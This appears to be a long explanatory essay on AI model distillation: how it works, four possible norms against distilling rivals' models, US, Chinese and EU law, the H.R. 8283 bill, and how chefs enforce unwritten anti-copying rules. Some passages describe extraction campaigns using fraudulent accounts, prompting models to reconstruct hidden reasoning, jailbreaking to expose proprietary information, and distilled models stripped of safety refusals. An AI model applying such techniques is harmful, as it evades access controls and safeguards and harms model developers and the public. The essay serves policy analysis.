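# Whether norms against distilling frontier AI models can hold without legal protection

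## What is distillation, and what would a norm against it forbid?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers described it in 2015 as a way to pack a large model's abilities into a small one, and developers now use it throughout the process of building language models. They distill their own models, models that others have released for anyone to download, and sometimes the models of competitors who have forbidden it. The companies that own the most capable models want to stop this last practice, but the law gives them little help, so stopping it depends in good part on whether AI developers come to see it as unacceptable.

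A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers keep the trained parameters, called weights, on servers they control, and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A customer can send millions of requests, and every answer could be used to train another model.

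Terms of service are the contract a user accepts when signing up. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give users ownership of the output but forbid them to use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also bar customers from training competing models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months since January 2026.

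### From probabilities to grades

The original method starts from an observation about wrong answers. An image classifier gives some probability to every label, including the wrong ones, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that these small numbers are informative. A good classifier will almost never take a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. A student that sees only the correct label misses this. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

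$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes the tiny probabilities large enough to learn from. The developer runs the teacher at a high temperature over a set of examples, records its probabilities, and trains the student to match them closely at the same temperature. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

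On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller network trained alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for this transfer. After they corrected one badly set parameter, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had not been trained on any. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

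A language model does the same thing with text, assigning a probability at each step to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer has those probabilities for its own models and can compute them for any open-weight model. API customers do not get the probabilities they would need, so Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), concludes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique is impossible through an API.

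A developer with API access sends the teacher a large set of prompts, keeps the text of its answers, and trains the student to produce those answers to the same prompts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this an abuse of the word "distillation", and Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes it better, but the looser usage has become standard. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to make small reasoning models from its own large one, R1, with about 800,000 worked answers, or roughly 4 billion tokens. By Epoch AI's figures, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so size still limits how much a student can learn.

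The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich cited in eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, compares it to maths homework, where students learn far more from a book that shows every step than from one that gives only the solutions. Many developers therefore hide the traces, and distillers try to recover them, for instance by asking the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

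In a third form of distillation, the teacher supplies judgments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for success, which requires something that can tell success from failure. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts verifying that 1 + 2 = 3, which any model can do, with judging whether a whole codebase has been translated correctly into another programming language, which only a very capable model can do. A developer without such a model can send its student's attempts to a stronger one and train on the grades. The student may never see an example that the teacher wrote. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, counts this as part of the current, broader meaning of "distillation", and it fits the definition above because a grade is an output. CNAS goes further and includes using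 a stronger model to clean training data, which extends the word to nearly any help that one model gives in making another.

### Why developers do it

Much of the cost of training a capable model goes on search. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many approaches, most of which fail, and receives a single score for each attempt. A teacher model has already done that search, so it can show a student model an approach that works. In one variant, the student writes and the teacher scores every token. Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models has the clearest figures, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reproduces. Distillation took a student to 74.4% on AIME in 1,800 hours of chip time, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours.

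That tenfold saving probably overstates what a rival could get, because Alibaba owned the teacher and could read its probabilities, which an API customer cannot do. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation generally cuts training compute (the computing power that training takes) severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. Lambert adds that a teacher's text sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons nobody fully understands, and that the best models still need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts. But he also describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A developer that cannot buy or finance enough chips can pay per request to use someone else's.

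Developers routinely distil their own models for the same economic reasons. Lambert attributes much of the strength of one mid-sized Claude model to distillation from Anthropic's larger one. Google trained its small Gemma 3 models with a larger teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, in which a developer trains separate specialist models in mathematics, code and other fields, then distils them into one. DeepSeek did this for its V4 model, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also sell distillation as a service, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

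A rule against all distillation cannot hold. A workable rule has to specify whose outputs are off limits, which ways of getting them are forbidden, or which uses of them are forbidden.

### What makes a rule a norm

A social norm is a rule that the members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce themselves, without courts. It can require the same things as a contract. In *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel found that a norm among French chefs gives the inventor of a recipe much the same protection as a secrecy agreement would, though nobody signs anything.

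Contracts, norms, laws and technical barriers differ in whom they bind and who can act on a breach. A contract binds only its parties. OpenAI's agreement with its API customers sends disputes to private arbitration and expressly gives outsiders no rights, so if a customer distils GPT in breach of it, Anthropic has no claim. Under a norm, Anthropic could still refuse to work with the offender, and the norm would also apply to a developer that had never accepted OpenAI's terms. A law binds everyone in its territory, whatever they think of it, and the state enforces it. A technical barrier, such as hiding the reasoning traces, requires no one's agreement because it keeps developers from getting the traces instead of relying on their restraint.

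ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This private policy is a form of restraint, but it becomes a norm only when other developers expect it of ByteDance and of each other.

### Four versions of the norm

An anti-distillation norm is a social norm among AI developers against training on a rival's outputs without permission. People who call for one have different rules in mind. From broad to narrow, they are:

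1. Never train on a rival's outputs, even those of an open-weight model.
2. Never train on a rival's outputs against its terms of service.
3. Never gain access to a rival's model by false identity or by bypassing restrictions.
4. Never copy a rival's dangerous capabilities without the safeguards that go with them.

Version 1 is close to what ByteDance reportedly imposed on itself. It would forbid much ordinary work, including the training of Ai2's Olmo models, which learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models, which learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the leading developers support, does not go this far. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes distillation from an open model under a permissive licence as authorised.

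Under version 2, each developer's lawyers decide what the rule forbids. OpenAI's API agreement bans developing competing models, except models that classify or organise data and that the customer does not distribute. Anthropic's documents are harder to reconcile. Its usage policy, as summarised in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission, but Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* tells customers that they may train models that do not compete with its own. Developers can also avoid version 2 by buying other people's conversations with a model, a practice described in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The buyer may never have accepted any terms and has not faked an account, so version 3 may not cover the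 case either.

Version 3 is about access, so "restrictions" here has to mean limits on who can use the model, how much they can use it and what it shows them, such as account bans, country blocks, rate limits and hidden reasoning. If the word also covered limits on what customers later do with the answers, version 3 would be the same as version 2. A company that signs up under its own name, sends ordinary prompts and trains a competing chatbot on the replies violates version 2 but not version 3. Sokhansanj wants public policy to target illegitimate access of the kind version 3 forbids and leave distillation itself alone.

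Official usage tends not to distinguish between the two. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Washington now counts false accounts, evasive access and plain violations of terms as theft. CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" includes contractual limits as well as technical ones, but it covers only work for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction. An American company that used false accounts against an American rival would fall outside that definition but would still break version 3.

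Version 4 concerns what the student can do and who can misuse it. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a distiller may copy the capability without the refusals. This version forbids the least, since most of what people distil is harmless, but it does forbid some distillation that versions 2 and 3 allow. For example, a developer might train a student on an open-weight model's answers about pathogens, as the licence permits, and release it even though it refuses nothing.

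### Lambert's chain

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a case that is hard to classify. A developer uses a GPT model through the API to produce a first batch of data, then uses that data to train a small specialised model, something like Ai2's olmOCR, which converts PDF files into clean text. The small model then processes a large number of documents, and the developer trains a third model, often from scratch, on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the third model is distilled from GPT.

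By the definition at the head of this section, the document reader is GPT's student, and the third model is the document reader's student. Whether the third model should also count as GPT's student depends less on the number of steps between them than on what is passed along. Here the third model learns mostly what the people who wrote the PDFs put in them, and GPT contributed some skill at transcription, so it is better not to count it. It would count if the middle model were a general chatbot that passed on GPT's own solutions to problems, because the third model would then learn the abilities at issue.

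Under version 1, the breach, if there is one, occurs when the developer trains the document reader on a rival's outputs. To forbid the third model as well, the norm would have to cover models trained indirectly on a rival's outputs. That would extend it to many other models, including Nemotron if its Chinese teacher models had learned from Claude.

Version 2 depends on the wording of the contract. The document reader does not obviously compete with OpenAI, though GPT models read documents too. The exception for classifiers does little to help, since transcribing is not classifying and olmOCR is public. If the third model is a rival chatbot, the customer has arguably "used" GPT's output indirectly to develop it, but no clause in the agreement settles whether indirect use counts. If a stranger downloads the data and trains the third model, the contract probably does not bind them. Hartford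 argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the user owns the output and may license it freely, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not pass to whoever receives it. Hartford builds open models, and no court has endorsed this reading.

Versions 3 and 4 would not forbid what the developer did, because it used its own account and ordinary prompts, and reading PDFs is not a dangerous capability.

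### The phrase "distillation attack"

Lambert brought up the chain while objecting to the term "distillation attack." Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which the company accused three Chinese developers, acknowledges that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method and reserves the word "attack" for illicit uses. Lambert thinks readers will miss this distinction. He expects policymakers who know little about distillation to associate the whole technique with crime, which would hurt the academics and small companies that depend on it. He argues that the accused developers got around the API's limits, and that this should be called jailbreaking or abuse.

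Lambert is right that the phrase blurs things, but his replacement, "jailbreaking", isn't neutral either, because it describes only a breach of version 3. Anthropic's complaint is broader. Its hallmarks of an attack include huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at whatever is most useful for training, and a customer could send those under its own name. Anthropic would still see that customer as building a competitor out of Claude's answers, while Lambert would say it is working in a grey area of the terms of service, along with much of the industry.

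## What can the law do about distillation now?

A company that distils Claude under its own name has probably breached a contract but broken no other law. If Anthropic closes the company's account and it returns under false names, it may also have committed a federal crime in the United States. Developers therefore have some legal protection under American law. It is stronger against people who use false names than against ordinary customers, and there is almost none against someone who has no contract with the developer and trains on a model's answers without deceiving anyone.

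### Copyright and patents

Copyright would be the most powerful claim, because it binds everyone, including a company that buys Claude's answers from somebody else. To win, a developer must own the copyright in what the distiller took. Sokhansanj points out that US copyright requires a human author, which an AI system cannot be. A customer may contribute enough to an answer to count as its author, but then the copyright would start with the customer rather than the developer. The developer owns its software code, but a distiller never sees that code.

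A developer could instead argue that the student model is an adaptation of the teacher, which copyright law calls a derivative work. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, explains why such arguments fail. A derivative work has to incorporate expression from the original, and copyright does not cover systems or methods. In *Baker v. Selden*, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system itself. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a federal appeals court reached a similar result for a spreadsheet's menu commands. A student model mostly learns how to solve problems, which copyright does not protect.

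A patent on a training method would let a developer stop rivals from using it. But a student model can learn from Claude's solutions to maths problems without repeating the training that made Claude good at maths. Sokhansanj adds that the frontier developers have not even alleged patent infringement.

Neither copyright nor patent law currently supports any of the four versions of the norm. If developers owned the copyright in their models' outputs, it would support version 1, which forbids all training on a rival's outputs, except where an open licence allowed that training.

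### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who obtains it by improper means. Model weights easily qualify as trade secrets, but a distiller takes the model's answers, which the developer sells to anyone with an account. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, so a buyer may study a product to learn how it works.

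The best precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which the Eleventh Circuit let a trade secret claim over life insurance quotes go ahead. The quotes were online, but the defendant had allegedly scraped enough of Compulife's database to threaten the company's business. Anthropic could try the same argument against the three Chinese companies it accused in February 2026 of distilling Claude. By its count, they drew more than 16 million exchanges from the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

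Sokhansanj thinks the analogy fails because Compulife had a proprietary database and also alleged that the defendants copied its code. The cases also differ because each Compulife quote was a piece of the database, so a scraper with enough quotes had the secret itself. A student model trained on Claude's answers doesn't get pieces of Claude's weights. It ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour, which is much closer to reverse engineering.

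Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. Sokhansanj concedes that the case would change if distillers obtained full non-public reasoning traces or token probabilities, but sees no evidence that they have. The White House has alleged, in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times, that distillers use jailbreaking "to expose proprietary information". A developer that could prove this would have a plausible claim, which would support the part of version 3 that forbids bypassing restrictions. The developer would still have to show that the distiller got the real trace, because a model that writes out its reasoning on request may produce a reconstruction.

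### Breach of contract

Contract law is the natural legal support for version 2, the rule about terms of service. The developer has to show that the distiller accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss, and the breach is often the easiest of these to show.

The developer's first difficulty is connecting the person who clicked "accept" with the company that trained the model. A lab that uses resold accounts may never have accepted the terms in its own name, and the same is true of a company that buys other people's conversations.

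Damages are even harder to prove. The distiller paid for its requests, so the developer loses only the business that the student model later takes from it. A court would need to work out how much of that business the student won because of the copied answers, rather than its low price or its makers' own good work. Contract damages only compensate for loss, so a developer that cannot put a figure on its loss recovers little.

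A developer that wins its claim still has to collect, and many of the accused companies are in China. OpenAI's arbitration clause might help, because Chinese courts enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention, though they may refuse on grounds of public policy.

American courts might also decline to enforce the ban on training competitors. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that copyright law barred its contract claim. An AI developer is in a similar position because it doesn't own its model's outputs either. But it can argue that a promise not to build a competitor is more than a promise not to copy, and some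 courts would accept that.

*Shadow Derivatives* argues that AI companies use standard contracts to get exclusive control over what their systems learn, which copyright law deliberately leaves unowned. The companies describe the model as a service, define the customer's output narrowly, reserve all other rights, and ban customers from training competing systems. The essay accepts that such contracts are legitimate in general, but it asks courts to look more closely at clauses that serve as a substitute for a property right.

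A developer does have one contractual remedy that needs no court, which is to close the account.

### The anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely ruled out the idea, which had seemed plausible for some years, that breaking a website's terms could be enough to violate the Act. A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court found no violation because the officer was entitled to use the database, even though the purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who secretly means to train a rival model does not violate the Act.

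The legal position changes once the developer cuts off the customer's access. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller who uses false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to get around a cut-off could fall within the Act. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to this situation. A company kept taking data from Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Act, although a breach of Facebook's terms alone would not have.

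The cut-off is therefore the important step. A developer that tells a named company that its access has ended, blocks it, and then catches it coming back has a much better case than one that only notices suspicious traffic. The case is less certain when a distiller uses a false name to open its first account. Anthropic could argue that its country block is a restriction on access, and the distiller could reply that anyone with a payment card can sign up.

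A company that won a suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would not recover much. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The cost of an investigation would easily meet that threshold, but *Van Buren* describes the relevant losses as technological harms to computers and data, so profits lost to a cheaper rival probably do not qualify. Prosecutors can seek prison sentences if they can get the defendants into custody.

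The CFAA therefore supports version 3, the rule about access, better than any other law supports any other version. Private law does not support version 4, the rule against copying dangerous capabilities without their safeguards, because none of these legal claims depends on whether the student model refuses to help with a bioweapon.

### No test in court

Sokhansanj's survey of July 2026 cites no lawsuit by a frontier developer over distillation. The closest case it mentions included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court reached the merits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China on their platforms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

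Developers' reluctance to sue makes sense. A suit against a Chinese laboratory would be slow, the damages would be uncertain, and any judgment would be hard to collect. A judgment against an American rival would be easier to collect, but the defendant could demand documents about how the plaintiff trained its own models, at a time when authors and publishers are suing over the same subject.

### The same conduct in China and Europe

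Lee writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and on what contracts or statutes limit that access. This fits Chinese and European law as well as American law.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, now forbids a business to use fraud or get around technical measures to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. On paper this supports version 3 more directly than any American civil claim, because it covers using the data as well as gaining access to it. An American developer would have to persuade a Chinese court that its model's answers are data it "holds", and that it suffered harm in a market where it may not sell. Political tension would make this harder. *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (The Straits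 Times, 2026) reported that when Washington threatened sanctions in July 2026, Beijing called the threats baseless and accused American companies of training on Chinese examples.

In the European Union, copyright also requires a human creator. The EU has a separate database right that rewards investment rather than creativity, but it covers only investment in collecting and checking existing material, and a model's answers are new material. The right is also reserved for makers based in the EU, unless a treaty extends it. The Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study and test a publicly available product.

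Contracts may be stronger in the EU than in America. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the owner of a database without intellectual property protection to restrict its use by contract, so the objection that defeated Genius's contract claim would have less force. EU countries must also make it a crime to breach a security measure to enter a computer system without authorization, which could apply to a distiller that evades a ban on its access.

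### Washington's answer

The US government has concentrated on punishing foreign distillers. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent all departments and agencies a memorandum called NSTM-4, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies offer products that look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also complained that distillers can strip out security protocols, which is the concern behind version 4.

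NSTM-4 commits the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it creates no offence or penalty. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that, the day after NSTM-4 was issued, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reported that in July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

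The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, numbered H.R. 8283, which the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, in any of three circumstances:

- the distiller circumvents access controls, identity checks or country blocks;
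- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or
- it violates terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model.

The first two roughly match version 3 and the third matches version 2. But the bill covers only American-owned models and only foreign distillers. Its definition would include a French company that trained on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms, but not an American company that did the same or one that distilled a Chinese model. The bill's support for a norm among developers is lopsided, because it leaves the American laboratories free to distil each other.

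The bill would require the government, within 180 days of enactment, to complete a first assessment identifying who had carried out such attacks and who had supplied the fake accounts. The government would publish the attackers' names. A committee of agencies would then vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American firms cannot export controlled technology without a licence. The vote would be compulsory only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns that Anthropic has already reported would not trigger it. The president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze the assets of any distiller the government had identified, including for past campaigns. The bill would not give developers a right to sue.

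Supporters see the bill as an extension of chip policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed it for closing a loophole through which China gets around export controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

The objections mostly concern the third circumstance and the quality of the evidence. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes the concern that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. One proposed remedy would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would drop version 2 and keep version 3. Another would require a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation,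 since the government might otherwise just repeat what AI companies told it.

Sanctions would also hurt American firms. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies, and that a full asset freeze would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends starting with the Entity List and keeping the asset freeze in reserve as leverage.

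H.R. 8283 cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, with amendments, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. In June Huizenga offered much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's version. Congress therefore still had to agree on a final text, which might or might not include the distillation provisions. A month later *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass Huizenga's act and the government to pursue Entity List sanctions against the Chinese laboratories.

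A newer, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

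### Should developers own what their models write?

All these measures leave model outputs unowned, and Sokhansanj wants them to stay that way. A right in outputs would let AI companies control what other people do with text that the companies did not write. It would also let frontier developers forbid others to learn from their models, even though they built those models on published research, open-source software and humanity's accumulated writing, and improve them with their users' data. A few companies with the most chips and users would then pull further ahead.

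Sokhansanj also warns that such a right could emerge without debate. If Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft to prosecute Chinese laboratories, the definition would probably spread to private lawsuits between American companies. Sokhansanj proposes action against fraudulent access and a limited antitrust exemption so that developers can share information about it.

The opposing case has not been argued as fully. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) comes closest, arguing that existing law is probably inadequate against large, state-affiliated extraction and that foreign competitors benefit from American research without investing comparably. But it asks for an improved H.R. 8283, not property rights in outputs.

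The best case for a legal right against distillation would start from that complaint about investment. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China can follow six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending. The percentage is a politician's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a copier can undercut the company that paid for the research, and investors have less reason to fund the next model. Societies grant patents to preserve that incentive to invest. Only a right that binds people who never agreed to a contract would reach a distiller that buys conversations with the model second-hand.

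Such a right could be narrow. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from reselling a rival's fresh reports, even though nobody can own the facts in them. The Court treated the news as property only between competitors, so readers could still repeat it. Later courts have confined the doctrine tightly, but Congress could give developers a similar right that lasted, for example, one year and covered only large-scale training of competing general-purpose models. Even a year would matter, because the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. Developers might then feel safe enough to show their models' reasoning again, which would benefit honest customers.

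Europe's experience with a similar right is discouraging. In 2005, nine years after the EU created its database right, the European Commission reviewed it and found no proof that it had increased the production of databases. A right in outputs would also need courts that could enforce it, so it would bind American and European companies, universities and open-model builders long before it bound a laboratory in Beijing. Frontier developers complain mainly about Chinese laboratories, and against them a property right would add little to the sanctions the government can already impose.

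## How do chefs and comedians stop copying without the law?

An AI developer can sue a distiller for breach of contract, though the suit may not achieve much. A French chef who finds a signature dish on a rival's menu usually cannot sue. An American comedian who hears a rival tell her joke may own a copyright in it, but enforcing the copyright usually costs more than the joke is worth. Chefs still invent dishes and comedians still write jokes, and people in both trades say they despise and punish copying. Most of the evidence comes from asking them, so it is more reliable about what the rules are than about how often people break them.

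### Why recipes fall outside the law

Top chefs can lose a lot when others copy their recipes. The Michelin guide, which awards stars to the best restaurants, favours those that regularly offer new recipes, and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by up to half. In *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Fauchart and von Hippel review the legal protections a chef might want and find little that helps.

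Fine-dining recipes seldom qualify for patents, which require an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to others in the field. Copyright covers the prose and photographs in a cookbook but not the ingredients, proportions and methods, the parts a rival chef wants. A chef in Bocconi University's *Revealing Secret Recipes* complains that even if copyright did cover them, a small change might be enough to get around it.

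Trade secret law is more promising, because diners never see some of the techniques and ingredients behind a dish. Chefs sometimes write to a former employee's new restaurant to warn that the employee is not allowed to reveal what he learned. But they hardly ever go to court if he does, because they think a lawsuit would be too difficult and expensive. None of the chefs Fauchart and von Hippel interviewed could recall such a lawsuit.

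### Three unwritten rules

Fauchart and von Hippel asked twelve leading chefs with restaurants near Paris for an interview, and ten agreed. Seven of the ten had Michelin stars. All ten described the same three rules, which nobody had written down:

1. A chef must not copy another chef's recipe exactly.
2. A chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not pass it on without permission.
3. A chef must credit the author of a recipe.

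The first rule allows a chef to develop a variation on a colleague's dish. Nobody could say precisely how different the variation has to be, but chefs believe they can recognize a copy. The second rule lets a chef tell one colleague something without telling the whole trade. The third gives chefs a reason to publish recipes, since the author gets the reputation even if everyone can then cook the dish.

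One interviewee supplied a letter that shows how a chef enforces the third rule. A famous chef had seen a former employee cook the chef's recipes on television without saying where they came from. The chef wrote to him to complain of "rare ingratitude" and sent copies to colleagues so that they would know about it. The chef objected to the missing credit and did not tell him to stop using what he had learned. Young chefs learn by working in other people's kitchens.

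The rules also apply outside France. In March 2006, an Australian chef working in New York noticed that photographs on the website of Interlude, a restaurant in Melbourne, looked identical to dishes at famous American restaurants. The chef posted links to photographs of Interlude's dishes and the American ones on eGullet, an online forum for chefs and enthusiasts. Interlude's owner, Robin Wickens, took his photographs down and replied that he had picked up ideas while working at Alinea in Chicago, and that people would always imitate such techniques and evolve them. Most forum members harshly criticized him for changing them so little. The discussion lasted five days, newspapers reported the story, and Wickens sent letters of apology to the chefs of Alinea and WD-50, a restaurant in New York.

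Alinea's co-owner agreed that there was no legal case against Wickens. But the informal case was unusually easy to make, because Wickens had copied even the arrangement of the food on the plate, and anyone could compare the photographs.

### Do French chefs act on the rules?

People often profess rules they do not follow, so Fauchart and von Hippel looked for evidence that chefs treat suspected rule-breakers differently. To do this, they used the requests for help that chefs often make to one another. In their survey, 90% of chefs had been asked for information about a recipe at least once in the past year, and 28% had been asked six or more times.

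They sent questionnaires to 485 chefs in the Michelin guide and got 104 back, 94 of them usable. Each chef described the most recent request for information he had granted and the most recent one he had refused. For each, he said whether he had expected the colleague to copy the recipe exactly, to ask before passing the information on, and to give him credit. If chefs enforce the rules, they should have expected worse behaviour from the colleagues they turned away.

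Expectations and refusals were linked. If the two were unrelated, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 0.35% of the time for exact copying and less than 1.4% of the time for credit. For passing on secrets the figure was 6.3%, above the usual 5% threshold, although Fauchart and von Hippel treat all three results as significant. They used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double these figures, but those for copying and credit would stay below 5%.

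These numbers show that there is probably some difference, but Fauchart and von Hippel don't report how big it is. A chef whom others suspect of copying might be slightly less likely to get help or might get none at all.

It is also unclear whether the refusals were punishments. A chef who keeps a secret from an indiscreet colleague may only be protecting the secret. Fauchart and von Hippel accept this and answer that a chef with a bad reputation gets less help either way. That is a fair answer about deterrence. But a chef gives up very little by protecting his own secrets, so these refusals don't show whether he would give something up to punish a colleague who had copied from somebody else.

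Chefs can protect only their secrets by refusing to share, and much of their work isn't secret. Half of the chefs said that at most a quarter of their recipes would be hard for another chef to reproduce without their help. To protect their other recipes, chefs have to rely on colleagues' sense of honour and fear of gossip, neither of which the survey measured.

The survey does explain why chefs share. Of 68 chefs who described a request they had granted, 22 expected the colleague to be more willing to help them in future, and only 4 expected the colleague to be less willing. After a refusal, 23 of 68 expected the colleague to be less willing. Most of the others expected no change, often because they and the colleague already traded information regularly. A chef who loses colleagues' trust therefore loses access to information he uses in his work.

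Chefs may also have justified their refusals by deciding afterwards that the colleague was untrustworthy. Fauchart and von Hippel tried to limit this by hiding the survey's purpose and scattering the relevant questions among others. They had less control over who replied. Almost four in five chefs did not reply, and none of the usable answers came from a chef with three stars. Chefs who care about professional honour may also have been more willing to answer questions about their dealings with colleagues.

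### The Italian experiments

Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona worked with eight Michelin-listed chefs in Milan to write realistic scenarios about sharing recipes and techniques with colleagues. These chefs named the same three rules as the chefs near Paris. The researchers then sent the scenarios to the head chefs of 2,529 Italian restaurants and asked what each chef would do. Tuck School of Business' *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge* reports a 21.1% response rate and 492 complete surveys.

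*Kitchen confidential?* (2013), the first paper from this work, examines how chefs decide whether to share knowledge. The chefs were more willing to share with colleagues who had good reputations or whose behaviour they could easily observe, such as neighbours, and less willing to share with competitors. The paper concludes that norms matter but are "not complete substitutes" for other ways of protecting knowledge. The chefs' reluctance to share with competitors supports this, since a chef who fully trusted the norms would have less reason to keep things from a rival.

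In *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*, Todesco reports that chefs who punish a colleague commonly stop sharing knowledge, stop lending ingredients and staff, or tell others what the colleague did. Chefs were 17.2% less likely to punish an offender with a good reputation and 18.4% more likely to punish one who worked nearby.

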